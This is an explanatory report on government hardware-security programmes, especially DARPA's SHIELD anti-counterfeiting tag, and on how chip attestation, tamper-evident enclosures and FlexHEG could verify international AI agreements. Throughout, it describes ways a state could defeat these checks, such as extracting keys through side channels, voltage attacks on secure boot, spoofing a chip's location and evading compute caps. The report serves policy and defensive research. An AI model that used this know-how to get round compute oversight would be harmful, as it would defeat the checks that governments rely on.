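# Government Hardware-Security Research and the Verification of AI Chips

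## What are these programmes, and what terms are needed to follow them?

Hardware security is the part of computer security that deals with the physical machine, including whether a chip is genuine, whether someone has altered its circuits, and whether an attacker can read the secrets inside it. The American and British governments have funded research in the field for about two decades, mainly to keep counterfeit, altered or hackable electronics out of weapons, infrastructure and consumer devices. More recently, researchers who study international agreements on AI have taken an interest in the same technology, because states that agree to limit how they develop or use advanced AI would want to check on one another, and much of that checking would have to happen at the chips.

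A defence buyer wants to know whether a chip is safe for its owner to use, while a treaty verifier wants to know whether the owner is telling the truth about it. The buyer is trying to protect the owner from outsiders such as a foreign factory, a dishonest parts dealer or a hacker. The verifier's suspect is the owner, who is well placed to cheat because they keep the chip in their own building, can take apart as many samples as they can afford, and may be a government.

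In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call the party that must demonstrate its compliance the "prover" and the party that judges the evidence the "verifier". Under some agreements, each state would be both. The verifier's task is harder if it also distrusts the companies that designed and made the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect this difficulty above all in an agreement between the United States and China.

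Security engineers write such assumptions down in a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what they want. A feature that is strong under one threat model can be useless under another. For example, a numbered seal on a server protects an honest owner against a thief, but it does nothing against an owner who has spare seals.

### From a design file to a data centre

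An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). The American company NVIDIA designs most of these, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A single accelerator is of little interest to a treaty verifier. Baker and colleagues set their threshold for large-scale AI at thousands of chips running for several months.

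*Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides chip production into design, manufacturing, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Designers work in specialised software and often combine their own circuits with blocks licensed from other firms. They produce a layout file that specifies the shape of every transistor and wire. Most design houses no longer own an advanced factory, as *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains, so they send the file to an outside foundry, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers. Another plant, or another part of the same company, cuts the wafers into chips, tests them and seals them in protective packages.

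An accelerator then goes onto a circuit board. Technicians load its firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware, and an assembler fits the board into a server along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. The server goes to a data centre and may later pass to a second owner or a recycler. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, splits a chip's life cycle into eight stages, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists as concept, design, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning, deployment and end of life. The last stage matters because counterfeiters recycle discarded chips, alter them and sell them back into the supply chain.

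Someone can alter the chip at several of these points. A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuit. It may change what the chip computes, make it wear out early or open a secret channel for data. The foundry, a single rogue engineer there or a person who intercepts the layout file in transit could insert one. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) deals with microcontrollers, which are much simpler than AI chips. It identifies design and manufacturing as the most likely stages for inserting a Trojan and adds that a careful attacker can keep it dormant during ordinary tests. Changes to firmware tend to come later, during programming, repair or refurbishment, when they can be mistaken for legitimate reprogramming.

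Copying is mostly a problem at the foundry, which holds the complete layout. A dishonest foundry can pirate the design or make extra chips without the designer's consent. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024) attributes both risks to outsourced fabrication. Reverse engineering, which means reconstructing a design from the finished chip, is more likely at testing and recycling plants, according to *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025).

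Genuine, unaltered chips can also go to the wrong buyer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

The remaining threat is misuse, where the rightful owner runs a computation that they promised not to run. This is the treaty verifier's main concern. Because misuse need not involve tampering, it falls outside the usual catalogues of chip threats. The National Security Agency's catalogue for custom chips, for instance, covers deliberate threats during development and manufacturing, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

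NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a metric for how severe a threat becomes when adversaries at different stages of the supply chain work together. This comes closer to the treaty case, because a state with its own chip industry could order such collusion.

### A server that signs a statement about itself

One example introduces most of the remaining terms. An operator runs a GPU server, and an inspector in another country wants to know what it is but cannot visit. She sends the server a random number, called a nonce, and requests a report. A small processor inside the GPU collects measurements of the low-level software on the chip. Each measurement is a short digest that changes if the software changes. The processor signs the measurements and the nonce together, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.

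The inspector then checks the report. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, gives the order for the company's Hopper generation of GPUs: validate the chain of certificates behind the GPU's key, verify the signature on the report, then compare the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a field for whether the nonce in the report matches the one sent. This check stops the operator from replaying an old report after changing the software.

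This procedure is called remote attestation. A device sends a distant party a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. NVIDIA offers it to customers as proof that a GPU is genuine and carries authentic NVIDIA firmware. The company has extended attestation to several of its network cards and switches, which have their own firmware.

The report is only as reliable as whatever produced it. If firmware measures the driver, something else has to check the firmware, and so on down to the hardware root of trust, a small part of a chip or board that everyone trusts by assumption and on which all the other checks rest. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* allows for a root of trust inside the device or in a separate component beside it. A root of trust also supports secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system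 software. The chip's vendor normally approves the software. This suits a customer who trusts the vendor better than it suits a rival government, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the vendor could hand this authority over to an agreed verifier.

An operator who wants to lie might extract the secret key and use it to sign invented reports on another computer. One way to get the key is through a side channel, in which a working chip leaks information through its power use, timing or radio emissions rather than through its intended output. An attacker with a probe and enough patience can sometimes reconstruct the key from the leak. The operator could also open the package and interfere with the circuit directly. Or, if the operator's government had influence over the foundry, the root of trust might have arrived with a Trojan that signs false measurements on cue, and those measurements would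 pass the inspector's signature check.

Designers defend against physical attack in two ways. Tamper evidence means that interference leaves a visible trace, such as a broken seal or a cracked coating. Tamper response means that the device erases its secrets or stops working in reaction to interference. Tamper evidence is cheaper, but someone has to check for the trace, so Baker and colleagues pair it with random inspections.

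NIST's standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140-3, defines four increasing levels of security that cover both physical attacks and side channels. Mainstream AI hardware had only limited protection against such attacks when CNAS surveyed it in December 2024. The protections in NVIDIA's H100, then a leading accelerator, could not withstand an adversary with physical access, and a treaty verifier has to assume that the adversary has such access.

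Even from a truthful report, the inspector would learn only that one genuine GPU was running known firmware when she asked. She would not learn where it was, what model it was training, or whether the operator had ten thousand more that did not respond. Confidential computing addresses part of this gap by isolating data while a chip processes them. Two parties can agree on a program, feed it encrypted inputs and receive a signed result without seeing each other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has used an early version in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic, an AI developer, and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology.

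A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is any function in or attached to an AI chip that reports or limits how or where the chip is used. Many HEMs use attestation.

### Who pays, and for what

CNAS named several public bodies that could fund or coordinate HEM research: DARPA, NIST, the CHIPS Act's semiconductor centre, a Pentagon network of research hubs called the Microelectronics Commons, and Britain's ARIA. They have very different jobs and ways of spending money.

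DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, with a budget of $4.3 billion in fiscal year 2026. It pays outside companies and universities to do the research. In fiscal year 2015 it had about 210 government employees and some 2,000 contracts, grants and other agreements. Its programme managers define their own programmes, set milestones and track the teams' progress against them. The agency develops an idea as far as a proof of concept and leaves others to put it into use.

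Three DARPA programmes bear on AI chips. DARPA started SHIELD to make counterfeiting too laborious to be profitable, by placing a tiny authentication chip inside the package of a larger one. Its three phases were developing the technology, manufacturing the authentication chip and demonstrating it in a supply chain. SSITH, described in DARPA's *SSITH*, aimed to remove whole classes of hardware weakness that attackers exploit through software. AISS tried to automate the design of secure chips because, according to DARPA's *AISS*, adding security to a chip after its design is complete is nearly impossible. Serge Leef, who ran AISS, told the military-electronics association AFCEA that he wanted chip security to be "as common as fluoride in water".

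NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, mostly produces standards and guidance, which private firms generally do not have to follow. Its Hardware Security Program works with industry, academia and other agencies to develop standards, guidance and recommended practices. Participants at a NIST workshop in January 2026 named common standards, including guidance for AI hardware, among their five priorities.

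The CHIPS Act of 2022 focused on building institutions. It gave the Department of Commerce $11 billion for microelectronics research. The money was meant to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center and a packaging programme, fund research at NIST and support up to three manufacturing institutes. A separate $39 billion was for factories and equipment. Commerce has since cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion.

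UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) brings together the public research councils and the innovation agency Innovate UK. It awards grants to universities and companies, usually by competition. Its Digital Security by Design programme supported a new kind of processor that blocks common attacks on a computer's memory.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British agency modelled on DARPA, but newer and smaller. Its staff first define a broad "opportunity space" and then shape a programme of £10 million to £100 million within it, as ARIA explained in 2025. Its programme closest to verification is *Scaling Trust*, which has nearly £50 million. The programme's 2026 call for proposals offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting three to eighteen months.

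The table also includes the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme, which accredits chip companies instead of funding inventions. Nearly all the intended users make, buy or run hardware. Scaling Trust is the exception because it concerns AI agents that negotiate with one another.

| Programme | Dates | Funder | Official purpose | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Foundry | Since the early 2000s | US Department of Defense | Assured chain of custody; no tampering or reverse engineering | Military and other government buyers |
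| SHIELD | From 2014; complete | DARPA | Eliminate counterfeit chips from the supply chain | Defence electronics buyers |
| SSITH | From 2017; complete | DARPA | Protect hardware against classes of attack that come through software | Defence and commercial system makers |
| AISS | Announced March 2019; teams chosen by May 2020; planned for four years | DARPA | Automate the design of secure chips | Chip designers |
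| Digital Security by Design | From 2019 | UKRI, with industry | Make processors that resist common software attacks | Makers of processors, devices and software |
| Hardware Security Program | Current; latest paper April 2026 | NIST | Standards and guidance for chips and their supply chain | Chip industry and its customers |
| CHIPS Act research programmes | From 2022; main award cancelled August 2025 | US Department of Commerce | Advance American chip technology and strengthen the domestic supply chain | American chip industry |
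| Scaling Trust | First projects December 2025; current | ARIA | Let AI agents coordinate, negotiate and verify securely | Developers and users of AI agents |

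## What would a verification system for AI chips have to prove?

Suppose that two states agree to cap the computation that goes into any one AI model, and that each gives the other a list of its data centres. Before relying on the agreement, a verifier would have to establish six claims:

- Each chip on the list is genuine and appears in an agreed register.
- It is where its owner says it is.
- It runs approved firmware.
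- It has done no more than a stated amount, or a stated kind, of computation.
- No one has opened it.
- There are no undeclared chips elsewhere.

A chip can supply evidence of its identity, location and firmware, as long as its key stays secret. It can also supply some of the evidence about its computation, but none about hidden chips. Its reports are much weaker evidence that no one has opened it, because an intruder may also have altered the mechanism that would report the intrusion.

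### How far a chip's own evidence goes

A chip shows its identity through attestation, and the verifier looks up the matching entry in the register. A fake with a copied key would pass this check. The register also has to come from outside the chip, so someone the verifier trusts must record every accelerator as it leaves the factory.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Tavenner (2026) writes in *Should We Track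 AI Chips?* that American policymakers have taken an interest in the method as a way to catch smugglers. The method also depends on keeping the chip's key secret. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location, for example by leaving the key in an ordinary computer near the server and moving the chip abroad.

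Secure boot and attestation check a chip's firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a common attack on secure boot. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that weakened commercial attestation when the attacker has possession of the machine. Such flaws can be expensive because manufacturers usually cannot repair the hardware after it ships. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

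Claims about computation are harder to prove. The H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but NVIDIA built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Even an accurate counter covers only one chip, so a developer could describe parts of one large training run as unrelated projects. A signed certificate can show that a particular job took place, but other jobs could have run without one. Baker and colleagues would require firmware that the owner cannot switch off, so that the record is complete as well as authentic.

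Researchers also disagree about how much detail a verifier needs. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) argues that measuring total operations, or the split between training a model and running it, would reveal little about compliance with a rule that bans particular uses or allows only approved models. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, wants evidence that uniquely identifies every pass of data through a model. Such evidence would help check compliance with almost any rule, but producing it demands far more of the equipment than checking a cap on total computation.

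A chip that has been opened can keep sending the same signed messages as an intact one, so the verifier has to rely on tamper evidence or tamper response.

For undeclared chips, the evidence has to come from sales records, satellites, informants and the factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on a count by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch had identified the buildings that housed 15% of them and the owners of 15.7 million. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not name. Epoch was looking for large sites in public sources, so a government with spies and inspection rights should do better. But satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, so they could miss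 sites that meet Baker and colleagues' threshold for large-scale AI, which is in the thousands of chips. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, with Tavenner citing an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips entered China illegally in 2024 and 2025.

New chips are easier to account for than existing ones. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty body could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Searching for hidden chips would then matter mainly when the agreement began. They expect that search to be the first part of the system to fail as AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

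### When the state is the suspect

A bank that rents GPUs can trust NVIDIA's keys even if it does not trust the data centre. Under a treaty, the same government may have influence over both NVIDIA and the data centre. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government acting together with all its domestic companies. Its collaborators could include the designer, who knows the chip in detail, the manufacturer, who can change its circuits, the cloud provider, who controls the building, and the user, who writes the programs. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would face nearly this situation, since American companies design most of the chips there.

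Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could assign hundreds of specialists to evading verification in secret. The state might also help design the verification equipment and introduce a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that is vulnerable to one type of laser. They think such weaknesses may be very difficult to rule out. Cankaya goes further and treats every chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made it domestically. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* reports that nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed. It also describes hardware Trojans that researchers made by changing only the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon, which left the circuit's layout untouched.

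The verifier has one advantage in that a state that wants to keep the benefits of the agreement has to cheat in secret. Cryptographers call such a cheater a covert adversary. If the probability of detection is *p*, and the state loses *C* if caught and gains *G* from cheating, it should expect to lose by cheating when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. Random inspection can raise *p* quickly. If a state has opened a fraction *f* of its chips and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one opened chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 1% of the chips opened and 300 examined, the chance is about 95%, assuming that inspectors recognise any opened chip they examine.

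For this reason Ansari argues for equipment that reveals tampering, without requiring that tampering be impossible. Ansari divides adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. Only states have the laboratories to edit a chip's circuits directly, and even they could hardly do it to thousands of chips. A backdoor inserted at the foundry is a more serious threat, because one change spreads through a whole production run. Sampling helps only if the inspectors can recognise the backdoor, since every chip they pick will look the same.

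Deterrence has other gaps. A state can practice an attack on its own copies of the equipment until the attack works reliably, and only then use it. Cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray might each cause a failed check, and Cankaya points out that a cheater could exploit that ambiguity. The threat of detection also won't deter a state that has decided to break the agreement openly, so only equipment that disables the chips would stop it.

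The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier, which may want to steal the models and data it is checking. A workable system therefore has to keep them secret while still proving what the verifier needs to know.

### One complete design

The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, is intended to meet most of these demands with one device. ARIA commissioned the three-part study that describes it. Ansari considers FlexHEG the most comprehensive verification architecture proposed so far.

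The design puts one or more accelerators in a sealed box with all their memory and a small separate computer called the guarantee processor. A conductive mesh runs through the walls, and sensors measure its electrical properties. If drilling or cutting changes the measurement, the device wipes its secret keys. It can also permanently disable the accelerator, for instance by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone unplugs the machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), another part of the study, keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that no one can trigger it remotely.

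Tamper-resistant boxes already exist for small cryptographic devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest FIPS 140 rating. An accelerator is much harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and air or liquid has to pass through the wall of the box to remove it. Repairs are another difficulty. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Operators would need either spare accelerators inside the boxes or permission to open them for repairs, which would give them an excuse for tampering.

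The guarantee processor checks what the accelerator does. It can be much simpler than the accelerator, so its makers could publish the whole design and let other governments compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. As a further safeguard, designers could install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and take a majority vote.

An interlock sits on the accelerator's data path, so all data and instructions entering or leaving must pass through it. This lets the guarantee processor monitor the traffic without relying on the accelerator's own reports. The interlock can also encrypt whatever leaves the box, which lets the guarantee processor control which other accelerators can read it and therefore how large a cluster can grow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to its neighbours would take about 3% of the chip's computing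 power. They favour putting the interlock in the network card, because an outside company could fit one to existing machines. A network card carries only the data bound for the wider network, though it could also read from the accelerator's memory.

To enforce the cap on computation, for example, each interlock keeps a separate count of operations for every accelerator whose work has fed into its data, and it attaches these counts to anything it sends on. Separate counts prevent double counting. If one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 and sends it back, a single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000.

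A developer might try to evade the cap by stopping at the limit, saving the model and re-importing it disguised as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying large imports by about three months unless an auditor has vouched for them. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer who wanted 10<sup>27</sup> would have to restart ten times and wait at least 30 months. At the end of a run, the guarantee processor signs a certificate that the run stayed within the rules, which the developer can show to the verifier without revealing the model.

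Checking what kind of computation a chip is doing takes more research. The developer would declare each mathematical operation as it happened, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random portion to see whether the answers matched. Software would then have to use millions of these records to determine, for example, whether someone was training a model or only running it.

The rules will change, so the device accepts updates. It holds the public keys of *n* authorised signers and installs new rules only if at least *k* of them have signed. With a threshold of four out of five, no government could change the rules alone. An owner might decline an update, so the device could also require a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version.

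FlexHEG does not cover chips outside the system. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists stockpiling ordinary accelerators and secretly producing new ones among the ways a state could evade it. A prototype measures power use, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that no one had fabricated the complete design or tested it against physical attack.

### Six layers, and what they need

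Baker and colleagues start from the tasks a verifier must do and ask how many separate ways there are to do them. The verifier must check that the owner has described its computing accurately, that the work described follows the rules, that the declared data centres are not doing extra work in secret, and that no hidden clusters exist. A system is about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a cheat will break the rules in whichever way is least likely to be detected.

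They describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle cover every task:

| Layer | How it works | New AI chips needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Secure boot and signed records of the chip's work | Probably, since current features are unlikely to be robust |
| Network taps | Agreed devices copy samples of the data passing between chips and compare them with the owner's declarations | No, though the strongest versions need redesigned parts beside the chip |
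| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments check whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | No |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | No |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | No |

The sensors depend on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that can rerun random pieces of the declared work. The verifier supplies and guards the machines, while the prover controls what leaves the room, so that an agreed answer can be released without exposing the model. The three layers that depend on people are closest to ready, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the value of these layers is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

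The technical layers are not fully independent, because taps, sensors and trusted clusters all contain chips, and a state that could corrupt the suppliers might defeat several layers together. Cankaya tries to remove this dependence with a system in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. Processors from separate supply chains each compute short digital fingerprints of the tapped network traffic and compare results. The verifier receives only the fingerprints. Later it picks some at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into an isolated room for examination. Cankaya published the proposal as a working draft to attract criticism, and wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) pursues a similar idea for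 two of the four tasks, checking declared work and finding secret work in declared data centres, but finding hidden clusters still requires another method.

### How ready is the technology?

Ansari sorted the proposals in the literature into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. The mechanisms are rated on a four-point scale based on technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in use.

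| Rating | TRL | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Physical inspection, coarse power monitoring, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Chip registers, software location checks, commercial attestation |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Operation counting on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, FlexHEG, attestation that can resist a state |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that start only when several governments have signed |

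Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. On-chip operation counting, cryptographic proof of training and hardware off-switches still require R&D, whereas the tools available now mostly suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. Physical inspection and power monitoring are exceptions, rated as strong fits for a treaty and already deployable. The ratings are one author's reading of published work and cannot account for classified research.

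Scher and Thiergart agree that the great majority of the methods they surveyed need years of R&D, but they argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if monitoring failed, inspectors could shut a declared data centre down completely and check that it stayed off. An early agreement to stop would therefore be easier to verify than one that let the chips keep running under rules. The unfinished technology is mostly needed to let permitted work continue with fewer inspectors and fewer leaked secrets.

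The estimated time to deployment depends on whether the design needs new accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Retrofitting FlexHEG to existing machines might take two to four years if the integration proves easy, and a basic tamper-evident enclosure might take one to three. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks out of reach.

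Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, followed by four years to deploy them, and concludes that the whole process would take six to eight years or more. It would have to finish before so many countries can make advanced chips that no small group can insist on the new features, which Ansari estimates will happen between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are uncertain, but a programme that began in 2027 and took eight years would finish in 2035, near the end of that range.

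Few of the government programmes set out to build a whole verification system, so the fairest way to judge them is by the parts they could contribute:

| Component | Claim it would support | What it would have to withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity that no one can copy, with a register | The chip is genuine and registered | Stolen keys; false entries from the manufacturer |
| Timed location check | It is where the owner says | A copied key in another machine |
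| Root of trust with secure boot and attestation | It runs approved firmware | Voltage attacks, side channels, a vendor under state control |
| A way to compare a finished chip with its design | It is genuine and has no hidden changes | Trojans from the foundry |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-responding enclosure | No one has opened it | A state laboratory; repairs used as cover |
| Small, open guarantee processor | It did only the permitted computation | Software attacks; backdoors in the processor itself |
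| Interlock or network tap | It did only the permitted computation | Traffic that takes another route |
| Workload-checking software and a trusted cluster | It did only the permitted computation | False declarations built to pass the tests |
| Updates that need several signatures | It runs approved firmware | Stolen signing keys; control by one state |
| Tracking from the factory, with inspections | There are no undeclared chips | Smuggling, old stock, secret factories |

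## Could DARPA's SHIELD tag prove which chip is which?

A register of AI chips is only useful if each chip has an identity that no one can copy or move to another chip. In 2014, DARPA began a program called SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense) to develop a cheap identity of this kind for ordinary electronics. Over about five years, the program produced a radio tag smaller than a grain of sand that fits inside a chip's package.

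### Old chips sold as new

DARPA created SHIELD because the Pentagon had a problem with counterfeit parts. DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), which announced the programme, cited a Senate inquiry that found more than one million suspect parts in two years. Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics* gives a military estimate that up to 15% of spare and replacement parts were counterfeit. Fakes had turned up in the Missile Defense Agency's mission computers and in night-vision systems for helicopters. The 15% figure is rough, and Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* reported in 2019 that no one knew how many counterfeit or recycled parts the government was using.

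Paperwork did little to establish which chip was which. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, by Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, gives the example of a component for the F-35 fighter that changes hands 15 times before installation. The three considered it unworkable to track custody through a chain like that. Kerry Bernstein managed the programme for DARPA, and his co-authors worked for one of its contractors, SRI International.

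In their terms, a counterfeit comes from the original manufacturer but is not what the seller claims. It may be a used chip from a discarded circuit board, a chip that failed its factory tests, or an extra chip the foundry made without permission. Sellers also print later dates or higher reliability grades on genuine parts. A clone comes from a different manufacturer, which has stolen or reverse-engineered the design and may have added hidden functions. DARPA wanted the tag to catch all of these, as well as chips secretly repackaged for an unauthorised use.

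### How the tag works

The tag, which DARPA calls a dielet, is a chip 100 micrometres square, about the width of a human hair, with roughly 100,000 transistors. It has no battery and draws power from the radio field of a reader held close. Ordinary radio tags connect to a separate antenna, but SRI put two antennas on the dielet itself so it would fit inside another chip's package.

*Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD)*, by Kane, Braun and colleagues, reports that each SRI tag has a 64-bit serial number and a secret 256-bit key. SRI wrote both into the tag's permanent memory before cutting up the wafer, and recorded them on a server. In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, Serge Leef, who took over SHIELD before running AISS, described another source of identity, the physically unclonable function (PUF). A PUF is a circuit whose output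 depends on tiny accidental differences between chips, so it works somewhat like a fingerprint.

The tag is unpowered for most of its life, so its sensors have to record tampering without power. Sandia National Laboratories worked on a thin film whose electrical resistance changes after exposure to temperatures of at least 220°C. A chip is likely to get that hot during manufacture or when a counterfeiter reprocesses it. Other sensors react to light, a sign that someone has opened the package. The tag is also deliberately fragile, so it breaks if anyone tries to pull it out.

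One authentication goes as follows:

1. An inspector holds a penlike probe within half a millimetre of the tag. The probe's radio field powers it.
2. The tag transmits its serial number, and a phone attached to the probe forwards the number to the server.
3. The server sends back a challenge, which is a number for the tag to encrypt.
4. The tag encrypts the challenge with its secret key and returns the answer together with its sensor readings.
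5. The server compares the answer with the one it expects. If they match and the sensors have recorded nothing suspicious, the part passes.

As in remote attestation, using a fresh challenge each time stops anyone from replaying an old answer. In *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD*, Jin and van Dijk (2019) showed that the example protocol in DARPA's call for proposals could fail to reveal tampering, and proposed a fix that needed very little extra circuitry.

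Scientific American also reports that the system would check the tag's GPS location. A tag with no battery can hardly receive satellite signals, so the location would presumably come from the phone and be only as trustworthy as the person holding it.

### What the contractors built

Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015) lists contracts of $12.3 million for Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million for SRI and $4.1 million for the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory. Scientific American put the whole programme at $50 million over four years. Handling such small tags took research in itself, and DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015) shows dummy tags that the researchers made to practise cutting, sorting and placing them.

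Northrop Grumman and SRI each produced a design. SRI's tag was 30 micrometres thick, and TSMC made it on a 28-nanometre process (the name refers to a generation of manufacturing technology). *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small “Dielets”* (Chorosinski, Sundaram and colleagues, 2017) describes Northrop Grumman's design, which called for a newer 14-nanometre process and a thickness of 20 micrometres. SRI fitted a tag into a small well in the package of a programmable Xilinx chip. It also demonstrated a successful authentication on an Android device and reported that a complete check took one to two seconds, including internet delay.

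Besides the speed, a verifier would want to know how often good tags fail to respond and how often the sensors miss a skilled attempt to open a package. Neither Bernstein and colleagues nor Kane and colleagues give these rates. RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) describes a plan to test the system by planting counterfeits among genuine parts. That trial would have usefully measured performance against fraud, but not against attacks by a government laboratory.

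The cost figures are less firm than the technical ones. DARPA's target was a penny or less per tag. Route Fifty still called one cent a target in January 2019, but that April *Using Advanced Electronics to Secure Supply Chains* (Leef, 2019) gave it as the unit cost. Leef told AFCEA that existing security devices started at 25 cents. RFID Journal reported that one wafer could yield 3.5 million tags, so at a penny each a wafer would bring in $35,000 to cover manufacturing, cutting and testing. That seems achievable in large volumes, but it doesn't include putting each tag into a package.

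Leef also said that SHIELD had reached TRL 6, which means it had been demonstrated in a relevant environment, and that DARPA was looking for partners to deploy it. He mentioned a large defence contractor, a future weapons platform and some semiconductor companies that might license the technology, but named none of them. DARPA now lists the programme as complete. No one appears to have announced a product that uses the tag, although DARPA intended AISS to build on the work.

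The business model may have been part of the problem. SRI proposed that chip makers send their products to a special facility, which would insert the tags and then return the products or ship them onward. This would have added a stop to a supply chain that already had too many. Buyers would also have needed readers and access to a shared server to use the tags.

### Would the tag stay with the processor?

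A defence buyer can refuse any chip that lacks a tag, so a counterfeiter must forge a tag or lose the sale. But an untagged accelerator in a secret data centre trains a model as well as a tagged one, so the tag could help only with chips the state had declared.

Among those, the likely fraud is to move accelerators to a secret site while the register still appears complete. Scientific American describes a similar case on a small scale. One of three men arrested in December 2015 wanted 22 military-grade Xilinx chips to export illegally to China. When an undercover agent told him that someone would have to steal them from a US Navy base, he offered to supply fakes to leave in their place. A tag would expose such a substitution unless the thief could move the tag to the fake.

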